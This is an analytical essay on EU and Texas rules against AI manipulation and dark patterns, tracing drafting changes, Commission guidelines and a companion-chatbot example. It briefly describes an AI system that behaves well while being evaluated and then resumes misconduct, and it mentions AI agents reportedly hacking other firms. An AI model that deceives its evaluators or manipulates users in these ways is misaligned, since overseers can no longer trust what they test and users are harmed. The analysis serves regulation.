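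Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, attribute the amendments partly to critics who had called the article unclear, too weak and unlikely to achieve its aims. They read the new words as an acknowledgement that the term "subliminal techniques" gave too little protection. They found no concrete evidence that AI had ever exploited a subliminal technique, and some researchers had proposed deleting the term. Parliament kept it and added the broader terms alongside it.

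Parliament did not define these broad terms, but they survived into the final law. This counts against the theory that legislators narrow manipulation bans because they can't say what manipulation is, since Parliament voted for a ban without defining it. The only sign of caution is the adverb "purposefully", which restores some of the intent requirement that the Council had removed. A technique must apparently be manipulative on purpose, but its effect on behaviour need not be intended.

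Parliament also specified how the influence must affect a decision, in nearly the same words the 2005 directive uses to define material distortion. But "materially distort" had been in the text since April 2021, and a court might well have borrowed the directive's definition anyway. The definition's counterfactual test, whether the person would otherwise have decided differently, had already appeared in the preamble of the leaked draft. Writing the test into the article makes it harder to ignore but may not have changed many outcomes.

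The change to the harm threshold matters more, and it both widened and narrowed the ban. Parliament deleted "physical or psychological", so that any kind of harm could count, and added "significant", which excluded minor harm. The ban would now protect someone whom a chatbot manipulated into handing over her life savings, but no longer someone it left with a week of mild anxiety, at least on a literal reading of the earlier text. The subscriber's position hardly improved, because her kind of loss now counted but the amount was too small.

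The drafters seem to have raised the harm threshold to offset the inclusion of financial loss. If any financial loss counted, every misleading discount written by an AI system could become a prohibited practice. Requiring significant harm leaves those cases to the consumer authorities. This is an inference from the wording. Zhong and colleagues compare the two versions but do not explain why the threshold rose.

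At the same time, the ban was extended to cover distortion of a group's behaviour and significant harm to a group, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had complained was missing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains this as a way to prevent discriminatory effects. Parliament also exempted subliminal techniques in approved therapy if the patient or a legal guardian had given specific informed consent. The exemption did not mention manipulative or deceptive techniques, so it did not cover therapy software that lied to patients.

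### The text that became law

The final article mostly follows Parliament's version, including its three kinds of technique, its test for the decision, its reference to groups and its requirement of significant harm. Parliament and the Council had both used the phrase "objective or effect". The final article drops the therapeutic exemption, and the preamble protects lawful practices instead, following the Council's approach.

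The Council had put "reasonably" before "likely", and Parliament's version left it out. The word is also missing from Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement. The adopted Act includes it again. This may have been routine legal editing, but it makes the ban slightly narrower, and it happened after the main political bargaining was over.

Recital 29, in the preamble to the final Act, also contains leftover wording. It still describes the ban as complementary to the 2005 directive and says that unfair practices causing economic or financial harm are illegal anyway. That sentence had justified leaving financial harm out of the ban, but the article now covers significant harm of every kind, so the two laws overlap much more than the Council had planned.

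### The companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b) changed in a similar way, but the disagreement was about whom to protect. The leaked draft prohibited AI that used information or predictions about people to target their "vulnerabilities or special circumstances" to their detriment, which described personalised manipulation fairly well. An app that detected that a user was loneliest on Sundays and timed its pleas to her for that day would have been an obvious case.

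In the Commission's proposal, the second ban covered only systems that exploited the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or physical or mental disability. The conditions on intent and harm were the same as in the first ban. The text no longer mentioned predictions about individuals.

The Council then added people in a vulnerable social or economic situation. The Future of Privacy Forum credits Parliament with this addition, but it was already in the Slovenian text of November 2021, a year and a half before Parliament voted. The covering notes mention the addition, unlike the removal of intent, but give no reason for it beyond the statement that the ban "now also covers" these people. The 2022 preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples.

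Parliament's version was the broadest. It protected individuals as well as groups, and it included their "known or predicted personality traits". Franklin and colleagues objected that Parliament's amendments mentioned personality traits six times without defining them. The negotiators left the traits out of the final article, which covers only age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. They may well have done so because the traits were hard to define, since psychologists have several competing accounts of personality and nearly everyone has some trait that an advertiser could exploit. But Parliament had not defined "manipulative" either, and that word stayed in, so the lack of a definition can't be the whole explanation.

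The removal of the traits matters more to the subscriber than the removal of the exemptions and adverbs. Parliament's wording might have helped her if the company had profiled her as someone who gets attached easily and had timed its pleas accordingly. Under the final wording, her loneliness matters for this ban only if it comes from her age, a disability or her social or economic situation.

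## What does the AI Act's ban cover now?

The Act bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques without defining any of them. The European Commission offered definitions in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published in February 2025, just after the bans began to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators have little else to go on until a case reaches the Court. The Commission also reduced the ban's scope a little further after it had become law by telling regulators to read it narrowly, partly because a breach can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

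### Four conditions and three kinds of technique

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold. Somebody must put an AI system on the EU market or use it there. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this requirement as a fifth condition.

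The Commission uses "subliminal" in the broad sense that Bermúdez and colleagues had described, which includes unnoticed effects on a person's opinions. Most of its examples are traditional ones, such as flashed text and masked sounds, but it also lists misdirection and distorting a user's sense of time. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks regulators may struggle to apply a test of how a person formed their opinions, which it considers highly subjective.

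Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. They typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. A technique can count as manipulative even if the person is fully aware of the attempt, as long as she can't control or resist it. So the companion chatbot's plea about lonely evenings could qualify, even though the subscriber read all of it.

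The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The European Commission says a model can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn good ratings from human raters. "Purposefully" in the ban therefore describes how the system behaves, regardless of what its makers intended. However, the ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

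The limits of incidental manipulation are unclear. Suppose a companion chatbot learned to plead because its developers rewarded long conversations. The developers could call the pleading a by-product, since nobody asked for it, while a regulator could answer that the training selected for it. The outcome would probably depend on what precautions the developers took, because an inspector can check those. If so, a requirement that began as intent has become closer to negligence.

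Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The chatbot's false claim about saved conversations clearly fits this definition. Hallucinations, in which a language model makes things up, may not count if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A more surprising example is an AI system that detects when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes its bad behaviour. The ban could presumably apply because the deceived evaluators approve a system they would otherwise have stopped, though the Commission does not say this explicitly.

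### When does influence impair a decision?

The Commission takes "appreciably impair" to mean substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few users know how a chatbot might affect their behaviour. A regulator who took that requirement literally would find impairment almost everywhere, so the test depends mostly on what counts as a "substantial" reduction.

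For the rest, the Commission borrows from the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. A regulator need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique is capable of changing the behaviour of an average member of the group it targets, judging by scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. If the manipulation is too personalised to be judged by its effect on an average member, the regulator may consider specific individuals instead. This helps the subscriber, since a company could otherwise argue that the average adult would ignore a sulky chatbot.

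A court may reject this reading. The 2005 directive expressly covers practices that are "likely to" distort behaviour. In Article 5(1)(a), the words "reasonably likely" apply to the harm, while the technique must have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. A company whose system had no such objective could argue that the regulator must show that the system actually distorted behaviour. The Commission answers that the two laws complement each other and need to be interpreted consistently, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

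### What makes harm significant?

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission judges whether it is significant by looking at how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant. Psychological harm may build up over time.

The number of victims counts, but the Commission says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". A company that tricked a million people into paying for one more month of a subscription would therefore probably escape the ban, however much money it made.

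A regulator should also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Harm from outside causes does not count. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life that the provider does not know about.

### What remains lawful persuasion?

The Commission describes persuasion as influencing people openly, with accurate information, while leaving them able to judge for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A service is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge in order to support them better, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions in order to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

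Consent can take a technique outside the ban. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and its users freely agree. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and complying with data protection and consumer law makes a finding of manipulation less likely.

Some of these contrasts describe typical cases and would make poor tests. The Commission writes, for instance, that manipulation often benefits the manipulator, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. But an honest salesman who profits from a sale the customer later regrets has still only persuaded her.

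### Two health chatbots

The Commission describes two chatbots meant to make people healthier, and says the ban covers only one of them. The table shows which of the ban's conditions each chatbot meets.

| Condition | Well-being chatbot | Quit-smoking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Met | Met |
| Technique | Exploits individual vulnerabilities to encourage unhealthy or dangerous habits; probably "purposefully manipulative" | Subliminal |
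| Distorted behaviour | Some users foreseeably follow advice they would otherwise have ignored, such as exercising hard without rest or water | Users try to give up smoking, perhaps when they otherwise would not have |
| Significant harm | Heart attack or another serious health problem | Only temporary discomfort and stress |
| Causal link and precautions | Provider could expect the harm and took no adequate precautions | No significant harm to trace |
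| Result | Prohibited, even if the provider meant well | Not prohibited |

Harm is the only condition of the ban that the quit-smoking chatbot clearly does not meet. It uses subliminal techniques, which the ban lists first, and the Commission does not say whether users agreed to them. The Commission notes only that the discomfort of quitting is unavoidable and that better health outweighs it. Article 5 does not mention weighing harms against benefits, so the Commission has added that step.

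Harm matters almost as much in the example of the well-being chatbot. Its advice is dangerous, so a regulator would want it off the market even if it were merely mistaken and didn't exploit vulnerabilities. The Commission says the ban exists to protect autonomy, but in its own examples the ban works more like a product safety rule, with manipulation as one of the ways a product can injure someone.

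### The 2026 review

The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need for changes, and nine said so in writing. They mainly thought it was too early, because enforcement had not begun and nobody had any experience to judge by.

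The Commission also drew on 547 responses to a public consultation from the summer of 2025. It reports that "a significant number" of respondents considered the list sufficient, but according to a footnote, it counted anyone who skipped the question as satisfied. Many people may have skipped the question because the consultation was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems, a different part of the Act. Just over 10% proposed new bans. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the public is content with the manipulation ban.

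Several respondents raised dark patterns and addictive design, and others raised AI companions. The Commission left all three for monitoring. It considers that Article 5 already covers the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs and may cover harmful AI companions, and that other EU laws deal with some of the rest.

That answer is nearly true by definition, because a ban that requires significant harm will tend to cover the most harmful cases and leave the others, such as the case of the subscriber's $20, to consumer law.

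The ban is harder to apply to companion apps that cause psychological harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines list an app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, as an example of significant harm. They place an app that becomes more engaging by seeming human, without causing unhealthy attachment, outside the ban. The case of a user who over a year sleeps less, sees fewer friends and talks to the app every night falls between these two. A regulator might be able to prove the technique and the impairment, and the accumulated harm might be serious enough to count. But the company would reply that lonely people seek out companions, so the loneliness came first. Without a comparison group, the regulator would struggle to disprove this.

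Children have better protection under Article 5(1)(b), which does not require proof that a technique impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include games built to be addictive and systems that foster unhealthy emotional attachment. The Commission says Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness in itself, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting loneliness may still breach the main ban in Article 5(1)(a). An adult who has lost sleep and company is therefore in the weakest position, because her case must meet every condition of the main ban and she has no obvious purchase to complain about.

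Severe harm is not always enough for a manipulation ban to apply, either. The same review found that neither ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Victims can suffer terribly, but the European Commission explained that these systems do not manipulate them into harmful behaviour.

### A ban defined by output

Legislators were already closing that gap when the review came out. A week earlier, in a letter of 13 May 2026, the Council's representative had promised to approve Parliament's version of a package of amendments that included a new ban. The European Union adopted the package in July, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

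The final wording covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. "Manipulate" here means editing the material, not influencing people. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

Providers break the ban if their system's purpose is to make such material. They also break it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the material. The ban exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown.

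This ban applies without proof of harm, lack of awareness or a changed decision. An inspector can test a system by asking it for a forbidden image of a consenting volunteer, without telling it about the consent, and checking whether it produces the image. The ban is still somewhat vague about which technical safeguards are adequate. According to the preamble in the text that the Council of the EU circulated in June, they could include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The preamble also presents the ban as a justified limit on freedom of expression, because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons.

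The ban on software that undresses people probably passed quickly in part because a ban on outputs is easier to define. The subject also helped, since few politicians want to defend such software. Applying the same method to manipulation would mean listing particular messages, such as false claims about what happens when a user cancels. Like other blacklists, it would miss whatever wasn't listed.

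### Has anyone enforced it?

The rules on enforcement have applied since 2 August 2026. Just before then, the Commission added 38 people to its AI Office, which supervises the largest AI companies, and opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

A complaint about a companion chatbot would go to either the AI Office or a national authority. Under the July amendments, the AI Office alone supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. If the chatbot company uses another company's model, the case would normally go to a national authority. Member states had until August 2025 to designate these authorities, but some were still designating them in May 2026.

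The first investigation to attract attention was about hacking, not the manipulation of users. The AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents. The headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the affair the rules' first test. This suggests that no prominent manipulation case came before it, but a quiet one is possible, because the AI Office has to notify only the company when it opens an investigation. It must publish any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding.

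*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the rules on time limits and companies' access to case files in AI Office proceedings were still a draft in October. The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to act, so a company that manipulates its users today could face a case well into the 2030s.

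## Why did the EU's dark-pattern rule exempt so much, and what would replace it?

The AI Act leaves ordinary dark patterns to other EU laws. The most direct rule against them is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on the duties of social networks, marketplaces and other online intermediaries. Article 25 forbids platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it exempts every practice covered by the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since most dark patterns are designed to get people's money or data, the exemption covers most of them. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a far wider rule in a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the 2005 directive and absorb its contents.

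### How the exemption got in

The Commission's December 2020 proposal for the DSA had no rule on dark patterns, but Parliament and the Council each added one. The Council's text of November 2021 covered only online marketplaces. Parliament's text, adopted two months later, covered every intermediary service, from internet providers to social networks. It forbade these services to use an interface to distort or impair people's ability to make a free, autonomous and informed choice. It listed five practices, including giving one consent option more prominence than another, asking again after someone has refused, and making a service much harder to leave than to join. The Commission could have updated this list on its own.

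The final Article 25 applies to online platforms, services that publish material supplied by their users, and exempts small firms. A platform may not design, organise or operate its interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not define manipulation, and a breach requires neither intent nor harm. Only three examples from Parliament's list remain, and only as practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines.

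The exemption is in the second paragraph of Article 25. Parliament's version applied "without prejudice" to the GDPR, which would have let regulators apply both laws to the same banner. The negotiators reversed this, so Article 25 does not apply to any practice that the GDPR or the 2005 directive covers.

The only reason given in the preamble is overlap, with the ban meant to apply to the extent that the other two laws do not already cover a practice. National courts and consumer authorities had indeed already used the 2005 directive against dark patterns. But two laws can forbid the same conduct, and the DSA elsewhere leaves consumer and privacy law intact without any such exemption. The exemption mainly determined who would handle a case and how large a fine a company could face. Under the DSA, the Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, while national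 authorities enforce the 2005 directive under laws that differ from country to country. Platforms therefore had a reason to want the exemption, and so did national authorities that wished to keep their cases. That these interests led to the exemption is a guess, because the negotiations took place behind closed doors. Difficulty in defining manipulation is a poor explanation, since the negotiators kept the word without defining it.

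### Two dark patterns that Article 25 misses

Suppose a social network shows new users a cookie banner with a bright "Accept all" button and hides the option to refuse behind two further menus. Parliament had put this kind of design first on its list. But the banner asks for consent to process personal data, and the GDPR requires that consent to be informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Because the GDPR covers the banner, Article 25 does not apply, though a data protection authority can still punish the network. Article 25 would not apply to the same banner on a newspaper's site even without the exemption, because a newspaper mostly publishes its own articles and is not a platform.

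Suppose an online marketplace tells a shopper that a discount on headphones ends in ten minutes, but the timer resets whenever the page reloads. The blacklist in the 2005 directive already bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the consumer, so Article 25 again does not apply.

A truthful timer is a harder case, because the directive probably allows it. If the discount really ends in ten minutes, the blacklist does not forbid the timer, and a court would probably allow it under the general clause. Whether Article 25 can apply then depends on what "covered" means. If it means that a practice falls within the directive's scope, Article 25 can never apply to the truthful timer. If it means "forbidden", Article 25 could ban pressure that consumer law permits. The first reading fits the word better, but it leaves Article 25 with very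 little to regulate, because the directive applies to almost everything a trader does to a consumer before, during and after a sale.

The exemptions leave the rule covering mostly design that has little to do with shopping or personal data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their forms for reporting illegal content. Two months later it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, in part because its blue "verified" ticks, which users could buy, deceived people about who was behind an account. These are real problems, but neither is much like the trouble people have refusing cookies or cancelling a subscription.

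### A ban for every trader

The European Commission published its proposed replacement, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November 2026. The explanatory memorandum cites a 2024 review of consumer law, which found that the broad principles of the 2005 directive and two related laws still worked but left gaps and legal uncertainty. The new law would be a regulation, which applies directly, whereas a directive has to be written into 27 national laws. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), enforcement is the more important reason for the switch. The Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

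Article 10 of the proposal takes its main wording from Article 25 of the DSA. It forbids traders to run an interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour.

| | Parliament's DSA text, 2022 | Final Article 25 of the DSA | Proposed Article 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All intermediary services | Online platforms, except small ones | Every trader with an online interface |
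| Effect on the person | Distorts or impairs free, autonomous and informed choice | Deceives, manipulates or otherwise materially distorts or impairs free and informed decisions | Likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort economic behaviour |
| Relation to consumer and privacy law | Applies alongside the GDPR | Exempts what the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers | Part of the law that replaces the 2005 directive |
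| Named practices | Five, all banned | Three, as subjects for possible guidelines | Ten, all banned |
| Who can add to the list | Commission | No binding list | Commission |

The words "likely to" make the proposed ban easier to apply than Article 25, since a regulator would not have to show that an interface had already misled anyone. According to the blog, any breach of the new digital rules would count as unfair in itself, so the regulator would also not have to meet the general clause's requirement to show that the trader fell short of professional diligence. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 10 does not require significant harm.

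The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye could then break the law even if they never pay. The subscriber who tried to cancel would have a stronger case. The false claim about her saved conversations is likely to deceive. A regulator who could not decide whether the plea about lonely evenings was manipulation could instead ask whether it was likely to distort her behaviour, and the experiments on farewells offer some evidence that it was. She would first have to establish that a chatbot's messages are part of its interface. They probably are under the DSA's definition, which covers any software, including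 apps.

It is less clear how the two laws would fit together. According to the Commission's memorandum, references to the 2005 directive in other laws would become references to the new regulation, so Article 25 of the DSA would exempt whatever the Digital Fairness Act covers. But *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new act is meant to give way to the DSA and other existing laws where they overlap. Each law would then defer to the other. The sensible solution is for Article 25 to yield first, which leaves no overlap and lets Article 10 apply, but a platform's lawyers could easily argue the opposite.

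Cookie banners raise a similar problem. Article 10 would bind newspapers as well as social networks, and a hidden refusal button looks like a clear breach. But if the duty to give way extends to the GDPR, responsibility for the banners might return to the data protection authorities. In *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), the digital-rights group EFF had asked for a firmer rule that would treat a banner as unfair if it overrides a refusal of tracking already sent by the user's browser.

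### Ten blacklisted traps

Besides the general ban, Article 10 refers to a new part of the blacklist with ten dark patterns that would be unlawful in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) names three: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission said that false claims that a product is almost sold out would also be illegal (*EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

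A draft had leaked two days before publication, and Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) counted ten traps in it too. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft's list included false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Accounts of both versions include fake notifications and false low-stock claims, and the draft's nagging pop-ups closely match the published version's repeated attempts to reverse a decision. Nothing suggests that the list shrank between the two, but comparing versions two days apart is unlikely to reveal much. The AI Act leak was more informative because the Commission had another three months to change that text.

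Euronews also mentioned free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Under the published proposal, a free trial leads to a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirms the contract when the trial ends. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, welcomes this but notes that it applies only to free trials. A company could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the first month.

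An inspector can check most of these practices without deciding what manipulation is, for example by using stock records to see whether a product was nearly sold out, or by counting how often a pop-up returns. The Commission's 2025 consultation had asked about a wider set of practices, which Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists. They included countdown timers that put pressure on people even when the offer really is limited, and "confirm-shaming", which makes refusal feel shameful. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) also wanted "emotionally manipulative framing" on the blacklist. That entry would have come closest to covering the chatbot's plea, but it is by far the hardest to put on a list, because an inspector would have to tell emotional pressure from ordinary emotional language. A general ban suits such cases better, because a court can look at the whole exchange.

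The Commission could add dark patterns to this blacklist through delegated acts, which let it change details of a law without a new vote on the whole. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a constitutional argument, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and it is debatable whether a new outright ban is a detail. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would extend it to the entire blacklist, including offline practices. Both positions seem reasonable. Adding a new kind of fake notification to the list is clearly an update, but adding emotional pressure would mean deciding what the law should forbid.

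### What the Commission left out

The impact assessment, the Commission's study of its options, contained two stronger measures that did not reach the proposal. One was a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. It was part of the preferred option, according to the blog, but the ban in Article 12 is narrower. Traders may not use profiling to target adverts at someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, and they may not base such adverts on specially protected data, such as data about health or religion. They don't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a trader who doesn't check is unlikely to breach the rule on minors.

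The wider ban would have mattered to anyone whose weakness isn't a protected category. If the companion company used the subscriber's log-in times to show her adverts for a more expensive plan on her loneliest evenings, Article 12 would probably not help her, because she is an adult and log-in times are not in themselves sensitive data. Article 10 might help if a court accepted that the advert was part of a manipulative interface.

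Difficulty defining vulnerability may partly explain the omission, but it can't be the whole reason, because the Commission was evidently willing to use the concept for prices. Article 13 bans personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm a consumer whom the trader knows to be vulnerable, and Article 5 revises the test for who counts as vulnerable. Profile-based advertising probably earns far more than personalised pricing, so a commercial motive is plausible, though there is no direct evidence of one.

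Besides age, credulity and disability, the revised test covers any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues see this as progress because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, is less satisfied, arguing that vulnerability online depends on the situation and that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness may change how a person responds to pressure. Under the proposed wording, loneliness would count only if it were serious enough to impair judgement. This is still better for the subscriber than the 2005 list, which did not include loneliness.

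Consumer groups and academics had asked for a more fundamental change. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, wanted the definition of the average consumer to reflect that everyone is potentially vulnerable online. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger called for a law against the full range of manipulative and addictive design. In their brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), they proposed making the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" a breach of professional diligence, which would have widened the general clause itself. The Commission instead kept the general clause and added specific digital duties, which gives companies more certainty but protects people less well against methods that none of the duties describes.

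### Addictive design and the off switch

The second measure the Commission rejected concerned addictive design. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. As Stanciuc explains, it applies both when companies design a feature to have this effect and when they could reasonably foresee it, so a lack of intent would be no defence. But it only requires companies to let users switch the feature off.

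In its impact assessment, the Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Unusually, the drafters recorded why they chose the weaker text. The recorded reason had nothing to do with defining addictive design, and the same definition would have worked for either rule.

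Domínguez de Olazábal finds the reasoning hard to accept, because people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing how to hold their attention. She adds that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such design to be opt-in. That figure leaves out people who opposed EU action, so it is poor evidence of what consumers want. A stronger argument for making it opt-in is that people who use an app compulsively are probably less likely than others to search its settings for a way to stop.

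She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, in which companies make the choice tiresome and the public blames the law. Article 29 partly addresses this fear by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. An off switch buried in five menus would seem to break that ban. But the ban would not prevent the more ordinary annoyance of another setting in every app.

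Her other objection is legal. Autoplay or a clingy chatbot might already be unlawful manipulation under Article 10, and a company could reply that its users were free to switch the feature off. The proposal needs to say whether that is a defence. If it were, Article 17 would weaken the general ban in the cases where it matters most, including companion chatbots. It also isn't obvious what the switch would turn off in a companion chatbot, because guilt-tripping is a tendency of the model that may appear in any conversation, whereas a company can disable autoplay with one line of code.

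The proposal also contains rules for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. Busch considers these rules especially important and says they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Losing control to one's own software is a different problem from being manipulated by a seller, but both could occur in the same purchase. If a shop's fake countdown timer caused an agent to buy something, the person would have paid without ever seeing the timer. Article 10 protects consumers, so a regulator would have to argue that misleading the agent distorted its owner's economic behaviour.

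### Is another law necessary?

Critics were arguing against the act before it existed. In February, PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarised an article arguing that existing EU laws already partly cover many of the practices, including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The DSA's negotiators used the same overlap to justify their exemption. Domínguez de Olazábal largely agrees about the law but draws the opposite conclusion. She writes that consumer law often forbids dark patterns, but they have spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through a complicated assessment every time.

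BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 Commission study in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. A single mild one was enough to be counted, so the figure is a poor measure of how much harm they do, but it does show that companies had little fear of the existing rules. The impact assessment estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, but this includes a value for lost time, which is much harder to price than an unwanted subscription.

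Business has supported at least part of the package. In 2025, BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce, which represent employers and retailers, joined BEUC in calling for reform of cross-border enforcement. Established companies can support such a reform more easily than a ban on designs they use, and stricter enforcement also helps honest traders against competitors who cheat. The concern for business models in the impact assessment suggests that rules on addictive design will be harder to agree on.

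Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the wording of Article 10 is still only the Commission's. Parliament has asked for action on dark patterns and addictive design since 2023, according to its *Digital Fairness Act* page. It may well try to restore the stronger default. The law would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which is a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable that would make it fully binding by 2030.

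## What happened to manipulation bans in US state AI bills?

Texas came close to adopting the EU's ban on manipulative AI almost word for word. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the state's House of Representatives, circulated a draft in autumn 2024, filed a bill that December and replaced it with a much weaker one in March 2025. The resulting law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, has a section headed "Manipulation of human behavior", but that section covers only attempts to get people to hurt themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. California and Washington State addressed companion chatbots rather than manipulation in general, and Washington kept a detailed manipulation ban.

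### A European clause in a Republican bill

The 2024 draft, titled *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had the same main clause as House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which Capriglione filed just before Christmas. In the bill, the clause applied to any AI system that "uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This clause came from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as did the other conditions, including distorted behaviour and significant harm.

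The bill also copied the EU's companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and added race, colour, religion, sex and national origin to the characteristics it covered. The autumn draft of this ban required "significant harm", but the filed bill required only "harm". Nobody seems to have explained the change, and it may have been a mistake. It would have mattered because a small financial loss could have met the lower threshold.

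Two other changes between the draft and the filed bill affected enforcement. Capriglione doubled the fines for prohibited uses, to between $80,000 and $200,000 per violation, but removed consumers' right to sue over those uses. TCJL, a Texas business group that works on liability law, reported that every business group that commented on the draft had asked for that right to be removed. Its removal has the clearest cause of any change in the Texas texts, and it had nothing to do with defining manipulation.

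House Bill 1709 exempted small businesses, which might have included many makers of companion apps. Most of the 43-page bill was about discrimination, and the manipulation ban took up one sentence. The bill required companies to use reasonable care when AI played a major part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, and to write regular assessments of the risks.

### The clause that lasted 19 days

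On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, House Bill 149, with two clauses on manipulation. One forbade intentionally developing or deploying AI to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. The other kept the old heading about circumventing informed decision-making but contained only one sentence, under which an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", as defined in Chapter 17 of the state's Business and Commerce Code.

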